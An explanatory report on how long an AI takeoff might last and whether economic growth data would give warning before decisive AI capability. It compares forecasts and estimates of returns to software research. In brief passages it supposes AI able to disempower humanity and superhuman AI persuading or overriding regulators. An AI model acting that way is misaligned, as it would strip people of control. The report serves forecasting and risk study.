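# AI takeoff duration and economic detection delays: would economic data give warning before superintelligence?

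## What exactly is being compared?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that helps people with part of their work to AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. The basic argument dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Companies are now deliberately pursuing something close to it. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

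People inside such a company can watch this happen. Outsiders may not see it because, as Chan and colleagues point out, companies use their newest systems internally first. Economic statistics seem a natural substitute for direct observation. Governments already collect them, and a technology able to replace most human labour should eventually make output grow faster, so a jump in growth could serve as a public warning. The warning would help only if it came while people could still act, and that depends on two periods that run at the same time.

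### Two clocks on one timeline

The takeoff duration, T, is the time from automated AI research to decisive capability. Automated AI research begins at month zero, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software without human researchers. Decisive capability is the level of AI after which a warning comes too late to change the outcome. Writers often equate it with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though there are reasons to distinguish the two.

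The data clock starts at the growth shift, s, which is the month, counted from the same month zero, in which AI begins to raise measured economic growth. Nobody can see the shift on the day. Output figures jump about for all sorts of reasons, so analysts need a run of faster growth, lasting q months, before chance becomes a poor explanation. Statistical offices then need another p months to compile and publish the last of those figures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monitor of indicators of AI-driven growth, averages its data over a year before judging them, which shows how q can build up. Published data therefore establish the change in month s + q + p, and the warning comes first when that month falls before month T:

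s + q + p < T

The difference between the two sides is the warning lead, T − (s + q + p).

In an invented example, decisive capability arrives 18 months after automated AI research (T = 18). AI starts to raise growth in month 6 (s = 6), analysts need nine months of data, and publication takes one more month. The warning therefore arrives in month 16, with a lead of two months. If firms adopt AI half a year later, s rises to 12 and the warning arrives in month 22, four months after decisive capability, so the lead is minus four months.

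Subtracting s from both sides of the rule gives q + p < T − s. The rule therefore compares the detection delay, q + p, with the time between the growth shift and decisive capability. The choice of month zero doesn't affect the result, as long as T and s are both counted from it. Much confusion in comparing forecasts comes from durations that start at some other point.

### Why growth may shift before or after month zero

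AI could be worth a great deal well before it can automate its own research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates that AI able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion, because about half of world output goes to human labour and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson assumes that firms deploy the AI wherever it is profitable. If they did so a year before AI research was fully automated, s would be −12. In the invented example, the warning would then arrive in month −2, two months before that automation, and the lead would be 20 months.

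There are also good reasons to expect a positive s. AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over completely. Chan and colleagues note that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. A laboratory could reach month zero while most offices still ran much as before. The wider economy would then catch up only after a deployment lag, which is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and that work changing economic output. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives several causes for a long lag: firms have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with incumbents that have already paid their fixed costs. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction but would be too expensive to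 replace millions of clerks. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market, in which case growth would not rise even though the technology to raise it existed.

Data centres make the definition of s less clear. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) observe that traditional economic statistics show AI only as upstream investment in data centres. This spending, minus the part that goes on imported chips, adds to gross domestic product (GDP), so building AI can raise measured growth before using it does. That rise would meet the definition of a growth shift, but an observer could reasonably take it for an ordinary construction boom.

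### Levels and growth rates

Takeoff ends when AI reaches a given level of capability, while the detection delay begins when a growth rate in the economic data changes. The same advance in AI can have a large effect on the capability level and a small effect on the growth rate, or the reverse.

In the simplest version of Davidson's account of automation, if AI takes over 20% of tasks, people can concentrate on the other 80%, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. A 25% increase spread over ten years adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, while the same increase over two years adds about 12. Once adoption is complete, growth can fall back to its old rate while the economy stays a quarter larger. So the strength of the signal in growth data depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what the AI can do.

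A change in growth also takes time to show up in the level of output. If annual growth rises from 2% to 4%, output after one quarter is only about half a percent higher than it would have been, a difference that ordinary fluctuations can easily hide.

The distinction matters just as much for AI itself. Software that doubles in efficiency every year becomes about a thousand times more efficient in a decade, but this growth is exponential, so its rate stays constant. In the kind of explosion that concerns forecasters, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that accelerating growth need not reach infinity at a fixed date. The most common equations imply that it does, but others give growth that is faster than any exponential and still finite at every date.

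### Effective compute and diminishing returns

To estimate T, forecasters need a unit of AI progress. They usually use effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does halving the number of operations the algorithms need for the same result. In Davidson's illustration, one operation spent on training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The unit lets modellers measure chip purchases and research advances on a single scale.

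The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on effective compute throughout. But in a 2026 update, the group conceded that effective compute has no meaning without a separate test of ability. To call one algorithm twice as efficient as another, a researcher has to compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same score, and the answer can vary with the test.

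Progress along this scale tends to get harder. Ord separates two causes. "Fishing out" means that researchers find the easy ideas first and have to work longer for the rest. "Stepping on toes" means that doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles what they achieve, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. Together, these effects make up diminishing returns to research.

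Whether they stop an explosion depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r = 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last, and the doubled workforce finishes it in about 71% of the time. If r = 1, it takes twice as much research, so the pace stays constant. If r = 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long, so progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, a formula the AI Futures Project also uses. An r above 1 gives a software explosion, which is accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI software, without more chips. The explosion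 cannot last forever, because r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits.

### Where each forecast starts and stops counting

Forecasts of takeoff range from months to many years, and part of the spread comes from what they count.

Davidson measures the time from AI that could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of every person now doing the tasks. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, while at 50% the transformation might already be under way. The time from full automation to superintelligence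 is a separate estimate.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher on 5% of its computing budget. People may still choose the experiments. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard for all of the research. The forecast ends at artificial superintelligence, which surpasses the best professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin between the best professional and the median one.

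The AI Futures Model uses a lower starting milestone, an automated coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff but need not work thirty times faster. It also loosens the requirements for a superhuman AI researcher, which now has to match the best human in research judgement and make human researchers obsolete. That milestone corresponds closely to automated AI research as defined above. An AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks comes between that milestone and superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project treats it as artificial general intelligence.

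| Forecast | Starts at | Ends at | Where month zero falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Usually between the two |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | At or before the superhuman AI researcher |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Superintelligence | At the superhuman AI researcher |
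| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research and development | AI progress runs ten times as fast | At the start |

The endpoint in the last row is a speed, so it doesn't specify how capable AI would be by then. Sources even define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

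Using the wrong duration in the warning rule can reverse the answer. Suppose a model allows 36 months from 20% automation to decisive capability, and AI research becomes fully automated 24 months into that period. T, the time from full automation of AI research to decisive capability, is then 12 months. If the warning comes 16 months after full automation, the true lead is minus four months. Using 36 months for T would give a lead of 20 months.

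Background assumptions also differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the computing power used for training fixed. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible and no government slows it.

Definitions of takeoff speed based on economic output are no use for this comparison. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A slow takeoff in this sense includes an economic signal by definition, so calling a takeoff slow doesn't show whether the signal would come before dangerous capability.

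### Decisive capability without superintelligence

The closest concept to decisive capability in the literature is Kokotajlo's point of no return, the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo expects an extended period of dwindling influence more than a literal day, so T is a range. Slow institutions also make T earlier. If a government takes a year to pass and enforce a law, it needs the warning at least a year before the AI that the law is meant to prevent.

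AI need not be superhuman at everything to bring that point about. Being very good at persuasion or cyberattack might be enough, and Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in narrow domains long before it does so generally. They also describe how a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive output, a lower bar than superintelligence, could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, careless or ambitious people do the damage even earlier, using weaker systems. T could then be negative, and a warning would be useful only if it came before AI research was fully automated.

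Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching for faster growth would have noticed the shift in power a century and a half too late. This is a single case, chosen because it fits, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily, but it shows that a lasting shift in power can come without a prior jump in output.

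Decisive capability could also come after superintelligence. A system that outthinks every scientist still has to wait for experiments to finish and for suppliers to make specialised materials. Chan and colleagues also note that the spread of the technology to rivals might preserve checks on whoever had it first. If decisive capability came later, T would run past the date at which the milestone forecasts stop, and the change would have more time to show up in the statistics.

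## How long does takeoff last in the compute-centric model?

Davidson developed the compute-centric model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model simulates AI capability and world output together, so one set of assumptions gives both a takeoff duration and a growth path. The median takeoff, measured as before from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, is about three years. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after the 100% mark. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, presents a public version in which anyone can change the inputs.

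"Full automation" below means that AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to that use.

### A distance and a speed

The model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with 2020 methods, even though nobody could have afforded it. Davidson takes the range of possible amounts from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used quantities such as the computing power of the human brain as guides. The median is 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run had used when Davidson wrote (about 3 × 10²⁴).

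Developers can close that gap by spending more money, buying chips that do more operations per dollar, or finding algorithms that need fewer operations. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of spending, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.

Takeoff covers only the last part of the increase in effective compute needed for full automation. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, which puts the 20% mark at 10³². The evidence for the size of this gap is thin and conflicting. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparing human brains suggests a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score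 about five IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points if the trend held far beyond the data. That seems more than enough to separate a worker who can do a fifth of all tasks from one who can do them all, and it corresponds to only 10 to 100 times as much training.

Firms also usually have to redesign a job before a machine can take over a fifth of it, so an AI that they can use without much redesign may already be close to doing the whole job. But the hardest tasks may require training on projects that last months, while the easiest need only examples that last seconds. In that case the gap could exceed 100,000-fold. Davidson considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

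For a given gap, the duration of takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation by Davidson, divides the gap by the growth rate. A gap of 3.5 factors of ten, crossed at 1.3 factors of ten a year, takes about three years. Takeoff lasts six months if the gap is one factor of ten and effective compute grows by two factors of ten a year, and 16 years if the gap is eight factors of ten and growth is half a factor of ten a year.

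### Why progress speeds up on the way

The full model calculates takeoff speed from investment and automation. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Spending on hardware research grows by about 17% a year, and cumulative spending on software research grows by about 25% a year.

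The model uses past data to link spending to progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on research has produced roughly five doublings in operations per dollar for hardware and roughly 1.25 doublings in efficiency for software. The software figure is roughly the r defined earlier, so Davidson's best guess for r is slightly above 1, on the explosive side.

Without any help from AI, takeoff would last eight years by a rough calculation, or 12 years in a more careful simulation that includes obstacles such as the time needed to build chip factories. But AI speeds up research on chips and software, and it enlarges the economy, which leaves more money for training. With those effects included, the best guess falls to about five years.

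A simple calculation reproduces most of this reduction. Suppose the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, so that progress is twice as fast when people do half the tasks. At the original speed, going from 80% of tasks left to none would take 0.8 units of time. With the acceleration, each small step takes time proportional to the share remaining, which averages 0.4, so the total is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32 units. That is 2.5 times as fast, the same speedup as in the simulations, and it shortens 12 years to just under five.

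Progress is more constrained in the full model because some tasks need machines or experiments that no amount of AI labour can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise GDP only about sixfold.

Because most inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. This median is shorter than the five-year best guess for two reasons. Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which cut the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The simulations also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, in which case progress is already fast when the economy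 reaches the 20% mark.

### The odds of a short takeoff

Davidson raised the simulations' probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because capability might jump. Davidson also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30% to allow for delays in deploying AI and moving researchers to new work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a summary post, gives the resulting probabilities, which all assume that full automation happens by 2100.

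| What the clock covers | Median training requirement | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research tasks only | 10³⁶ operations | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| All cognitive tasks | 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson also puts about 10% on a takeoff of less than three months and calls that figure especially fragile. New arguments could easily change any of his probabilities a lot.

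A lower training requirement for full automation shortens takeoff because it limits the gap in training compute between 20% and full automation. If full automation needs only a few factors of ten more compute than today's systems, then 20% automation cannot need many factors of ten less than full automation. Developers would also reach 20% automation while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap by using a larger share, without waiting for new factories.

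In the unadjusted simulations, lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ cuts the median takeoff for all cognitive tasks from 2.9 years to 1.7. The median for AI research tasks falls less, from 4.3 years to 3.7.

Widening the gap without changing the requirement for full automation makes moderately useful AI arrive earlier. That AI then has longer to speed up research, so full automation also arrives earlier, even though takeoff lasts longer. Davidson finds that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. To get a takeoff of more than ten years, Davidson generally had to assume a training requirement of at least 10³⁸.

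### How much of this counts towards T?

Takeoff lasts longer when measured by automation of AI research than by automation of the whole economy, because the AI research measure starts earlier. By the time AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may already be able to do most AI research, so the economy-wide measure leaves out the slow early period.

The research clock stops when AI can do all research on AI software and hardware, which is close to month zero. Davidson's adjusted median for that clock is five years, nearly all of which come before month zero and so don't count toward T. The three-year takeoff of the whole economy probably starts before month zero and ends after it. T in this model is therefore the part of that takeoff after month zero plus the time from full automation to superintelligence.

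Davidson expects that step to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. With human researchers alone, AI software was doubling in efficiency about once a year. After full automation, a developer could run enough AI researchers to expand the research workforce more than tenfold. If progress rose in proportion, the next doubling would take little more than a month. Davidson expects it to take a month or less, since the AI researchers would also work without rest and might think much faster than people.

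This could take longer if researchers have to wait for expensive experiments or months-long training runs, or if the remaining improvements are much harder to find. A very low training requirement could also slow it down. If 10²⁸ operations were enough, full automation might come before anyone had the chips to run a large AI workforce. Davidson still considers superintelligence within a year "more likely than not", according to the slides. This forecast wasn't the main subject of the research, so it deserves less weight than the simulated durations.

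Davidson's remarks on disempowerment suggest that decisive capability could arrive with full automation. If it does, T would exclude even this last year and cover only the time from the automation of AI research to the automation of everything else.

### The path of world output

The simulations also show how fast gross world product grows as full automation approaches. Davidson reports this growth as doubling times. The last column gives the equivalent annual growth rate, 2^(1/d) − 1, where d is the doubling time in years.

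| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | about 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | about 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | about 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

Without AI, output in the model grows by about 3% a year, so the growth rate has roughly tripled by five years before full automation. One year before full automation, the economy is growing fast enough to become 2.7 times as large in 12 months. The rows are medians taken separately at each date, so there may be no single simulation that follows this path. If takeoff did follow it, economic data would give excellent warning.

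Growth jumps in the last two years partly because each further task that AI takes over raises output more than the one before. Automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, and could raise it as much as eightfold under Davidson's assumption about how well abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by only 1.25 to about 2, whereas automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64.

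The path assumes no deployment lag. As soon as AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, the simulated economy gets the benefit. Davidson warns that the growth rates are therefore probably too high.

Davidson himself expects something very different from the simulated path. Capability may go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years, but if people keep AI under control, actual use may take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect growth. Workers and firms that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and many people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions. An AI company may also prefer to use its best systems to build better ones instead of selling them.

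Shifting the whole growth path later gives a crude estimate of the effect of delayed adoption. If firms put each advance to use three years after it becomes possible, measured growth two years before full automation would be 9% instead of 33%. With an eight-year lag, it would be the ordinary 3%. This calculation ignores the fact that slower adoption would reduce the money available for training and so delay full automation as well.

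In Davidson's model, AI is actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output several years before it could kill everyone. Davidson expects deployment lags to make the real gap many years shorter, and possibly negative. In the summary post, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year, around 3% of world output, by the time it could disempower humanity.

Adoption could also become very fast at the end, if superhuman AI persuaded regulators to allow its use or overrode them. Output might then surge, but too late to serve as a warning.

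### What happened to the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast and Davidson's extension of it, finds that both were close on spending and the price of computing power. Both badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting efficiency gains at about 30% a year when efficiency actually roughly tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold.

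Davidson's simulations had a median date of 2043 for full automation. According to the retrospective, the same model with measured inputs gives 2030. The AI Futures Project reports a similar change, from 2040 with Davidson's settings to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

It is less clear how much the duration changes. Davidson's slides already assumed that algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year, faster than in the main model, and doubled the exponent of that rate to allow for AI's help. With the measured threefold rate instead, the slide calculation gives about 2.4 years rather than 2.7. The simulations with a training requirement of 10³¹ give a median takeoff of 1.7 years, and their median date for full automation, late 2033, is much closer to the updated forecasts. Neither calculation is a proper rerun of the model, but both suggest that someone using it in late 2026 should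 think of takeoff as lasting roughly two years instead of three.

Takeoff in AI research may already have begun by Davidson's measure. The 26% share in Anthropic's figures for August 2026 is above his 20% starting point. The two measures differ because Davidson weights tasks by economic value and counts what AI could do across the field. Still, it is hard to argue that the starting point is far away.

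### Do the criticisms hold up?

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of Davidson's report, compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer thinks such a forecast is worth making but expects reality to differ from it substantially.

The review's most serious objection is to how Davidson estimates the gap between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. Much of Davidson's evidence concerns differences within one kind of ability, such as the range of human intelligence. An AI can be far ahead of people at one task and hopeless at another, so such comparisons can at best set a lower limit on the gap. The reviewer argues that Davidson should have used the largest of these lower limits instead of, in effect, averaging them. The estimated gap would then be wider and the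 predicted takeoff slower.

The logic is sound, and the effect could be large. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude and the slides' median speed, takeoff would last about six years. But a gap that wide is now hard to reconcile with recent progress. If full automation needs 10³⁶ operations, 20% automation would need only 10²⁸. Starting from 3 × 10²⁴ in early 2023 and growing 10.7-fold a year, the effective compute of the largest training run would have passed 10²⁸ around the middle of 2026. Anyone defending the wide gap therefore has to believe either that AI can already readily automate a fifth of all cognitive work or that full automation needs much more than 10³⁶ operations.

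The reviewer also objects that Davidson treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on computing power. The reviewer cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current systems, gained a larger advantage over an older language-model design as training runs grew. If that trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, the fixed multiplier would miss a further factor of about 150. On this view, estimates from small, easy tasks will understate progress on hard ones, which is broadly what happened. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the underestimate largely to a study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

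The reviewer also thought that a new trick, comparable to having a model reason in steps, might take AI to full automation within a few years, and that no forecasting model that assumes smooth progress could capture this. Davidson gives only about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The record so far favours smooth progress, although the retrospective identifies a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models spend more computing power on each answer. It doesn't classify this as the kind of breakthrough that would invalidate the approach.

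Davidson acknowledges a historical argument for a slower takeoff. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and checkers, so crossing the human range at nearly every job in under ten years seems suspiciously fast. He replies that the relevant range is narrower, because only professionals earn a living from these games, and that those projects had neither rapidly growing budgets nor AI to help with the research. In a separate review, Kannegieter gives five arguments for dates later than Davidson's median. Since then, measurements of the model's inputs have moved its dates earlier.

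Davidson partly allows for deployment lags by narrowing the gap, on the grounds that organisations would have no time to redesign jobs around weaker AI. The reviewer objects that a delay and a narrow gap can both shorten takeoff but produce very different paths. If developers always need some minimum time to put a better AI to work, progress can still become very fast, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Anyone who expects it to must explain why the delay would shrink towards zero.

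The delay before AI systems are put to use may well become short inside AI companies. They don't have to win over customers or regulators before using their own systems, and Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in only five months. The objection therefore weakens Davidson's estimate of how fast capability grows only a little. It weakens the output path far more, because a bank or a hospital cannot adopt AI the way an AI laboratory does.

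## How long does a software-driven explosion last?

Davidson estimated that going from full automation to superintelligence would take less than a year, reasoning that a much larger AI workforce would double the efficiency of its own software about once a month. How long this part of T lasts depends on whether later doublings come faster or slower than the first. Newer models calculate this by treating AI research as a loop, in which better software supplies more AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

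### The feedback equation

Let S be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let L be the amount of research labour. Economists who study innovation often assume that

dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the speed at which software improves and a is a constant. The two exponents stand for the diminishing returns described earlier. Stepping on toes puts λ below 1 (at exactly 1, parallel work carries no penalty), and the stronger the fishing-out effect, the higher β is.

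While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to S. Putting that into the equation and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(1/S) × dS/dt = c × S^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, because the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since r = λ/β, this ratio is the same as

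2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

which reduces to the earlier formula, 2^(1/r − 1), when λ is 1.

The equation agrees with the definition of r given earlier, which is also used in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. When λ = 1, solving the equation gives S proportional to W^(1/β), where W is all the research done so far. Since r = 1/β in this case, doubling W multiplies S by 2^r, which is r doublings.

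Papers define r differently. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, so when λ = 1, an r of 2 in this report corresponds to 1.5 in Ord's notation. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under both definitions.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month and parallel work carries no penalty. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient. The total time they take is the sum of a geometric series and varies enormously with r.

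| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 100% | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 14.5 months | 53.5 months |

The rows of the table differ mostly in the later doublings. The first five take 2.8 months at r = 2 and 9.9 months at r = 0.7, so even when progress is slowing, software becomes 32 times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from more and better chips. T can therefore be short even when r is below 1. If decisive capability is only five doublings away, T is under a year in every row.

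If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation is still useful if it describes events well for a while, because growth is so fast that even a short period can cover a huge range of capabilities.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's study of image recognition from 2012 to 2022. The computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, Epoch AI estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software vary widely.

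| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson also give a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt."

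They then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out much of what makes AI better, such as new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, which a software explosion by definition would lack.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) re-estimates r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, starting at 0.7 and 0.4.

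Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own numbers. Language models use ideas from image recognition, for example, so a count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas. Counting every paper on image recognition as well would include a great deal of irrelevant work. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Their alternative method uses data on OpenAI's computing power and staff instead of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r just under 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets almost the same result by assuming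 that efficiency and effort both triple each year. Both calculations include chips in research effort, but in a software explosion only the researchers multiply, so the relevant r would be lower.

On this evidence, a software explosion is therefore possible but not especially likely. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Davidson is an author of several of the analyses in this debate and most of the numbers come from Epoch AI's research.

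All these values of r describe a loop in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Reported gains among engineers suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been rising. If it passes 15% before AI can do all the research, the acceleration will begin before month zero.

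### Adding a starting speed and a limit

The ten-doublings example assumes a first doubling of one month and a constant r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the starting speed and how r falls as software approaches its limits. They measure from the point when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This threshold is more demanding than the one for month zero. The model assumes that from then on the company's computing power stays constant and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

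| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel work, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**The initial speed-up.** Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) a day. AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could therefore run an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million human researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold either way.

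Progress would speed up by much less than the workforce grows. Surveys of researchers in the field, with differently worded questions, implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, because weaker AI will already have found many of the easiest improvements. They assume that software, measured by how much research it can do, has recently doubled every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days.

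**The returns to research.** Davidson and Houlden start from the same estimate for image recognition as Eth and Davidson, then adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
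| Researchers no longer get larger machines with new easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen between now and about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the original one only because large increases and large decreases nearly cancel out. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that doubling, the other adjustments end at about 0.6. Whether the median shows acceleration therefore depends on a rough judgement about the value of extra capability, which can't be determined from the image recognition data.

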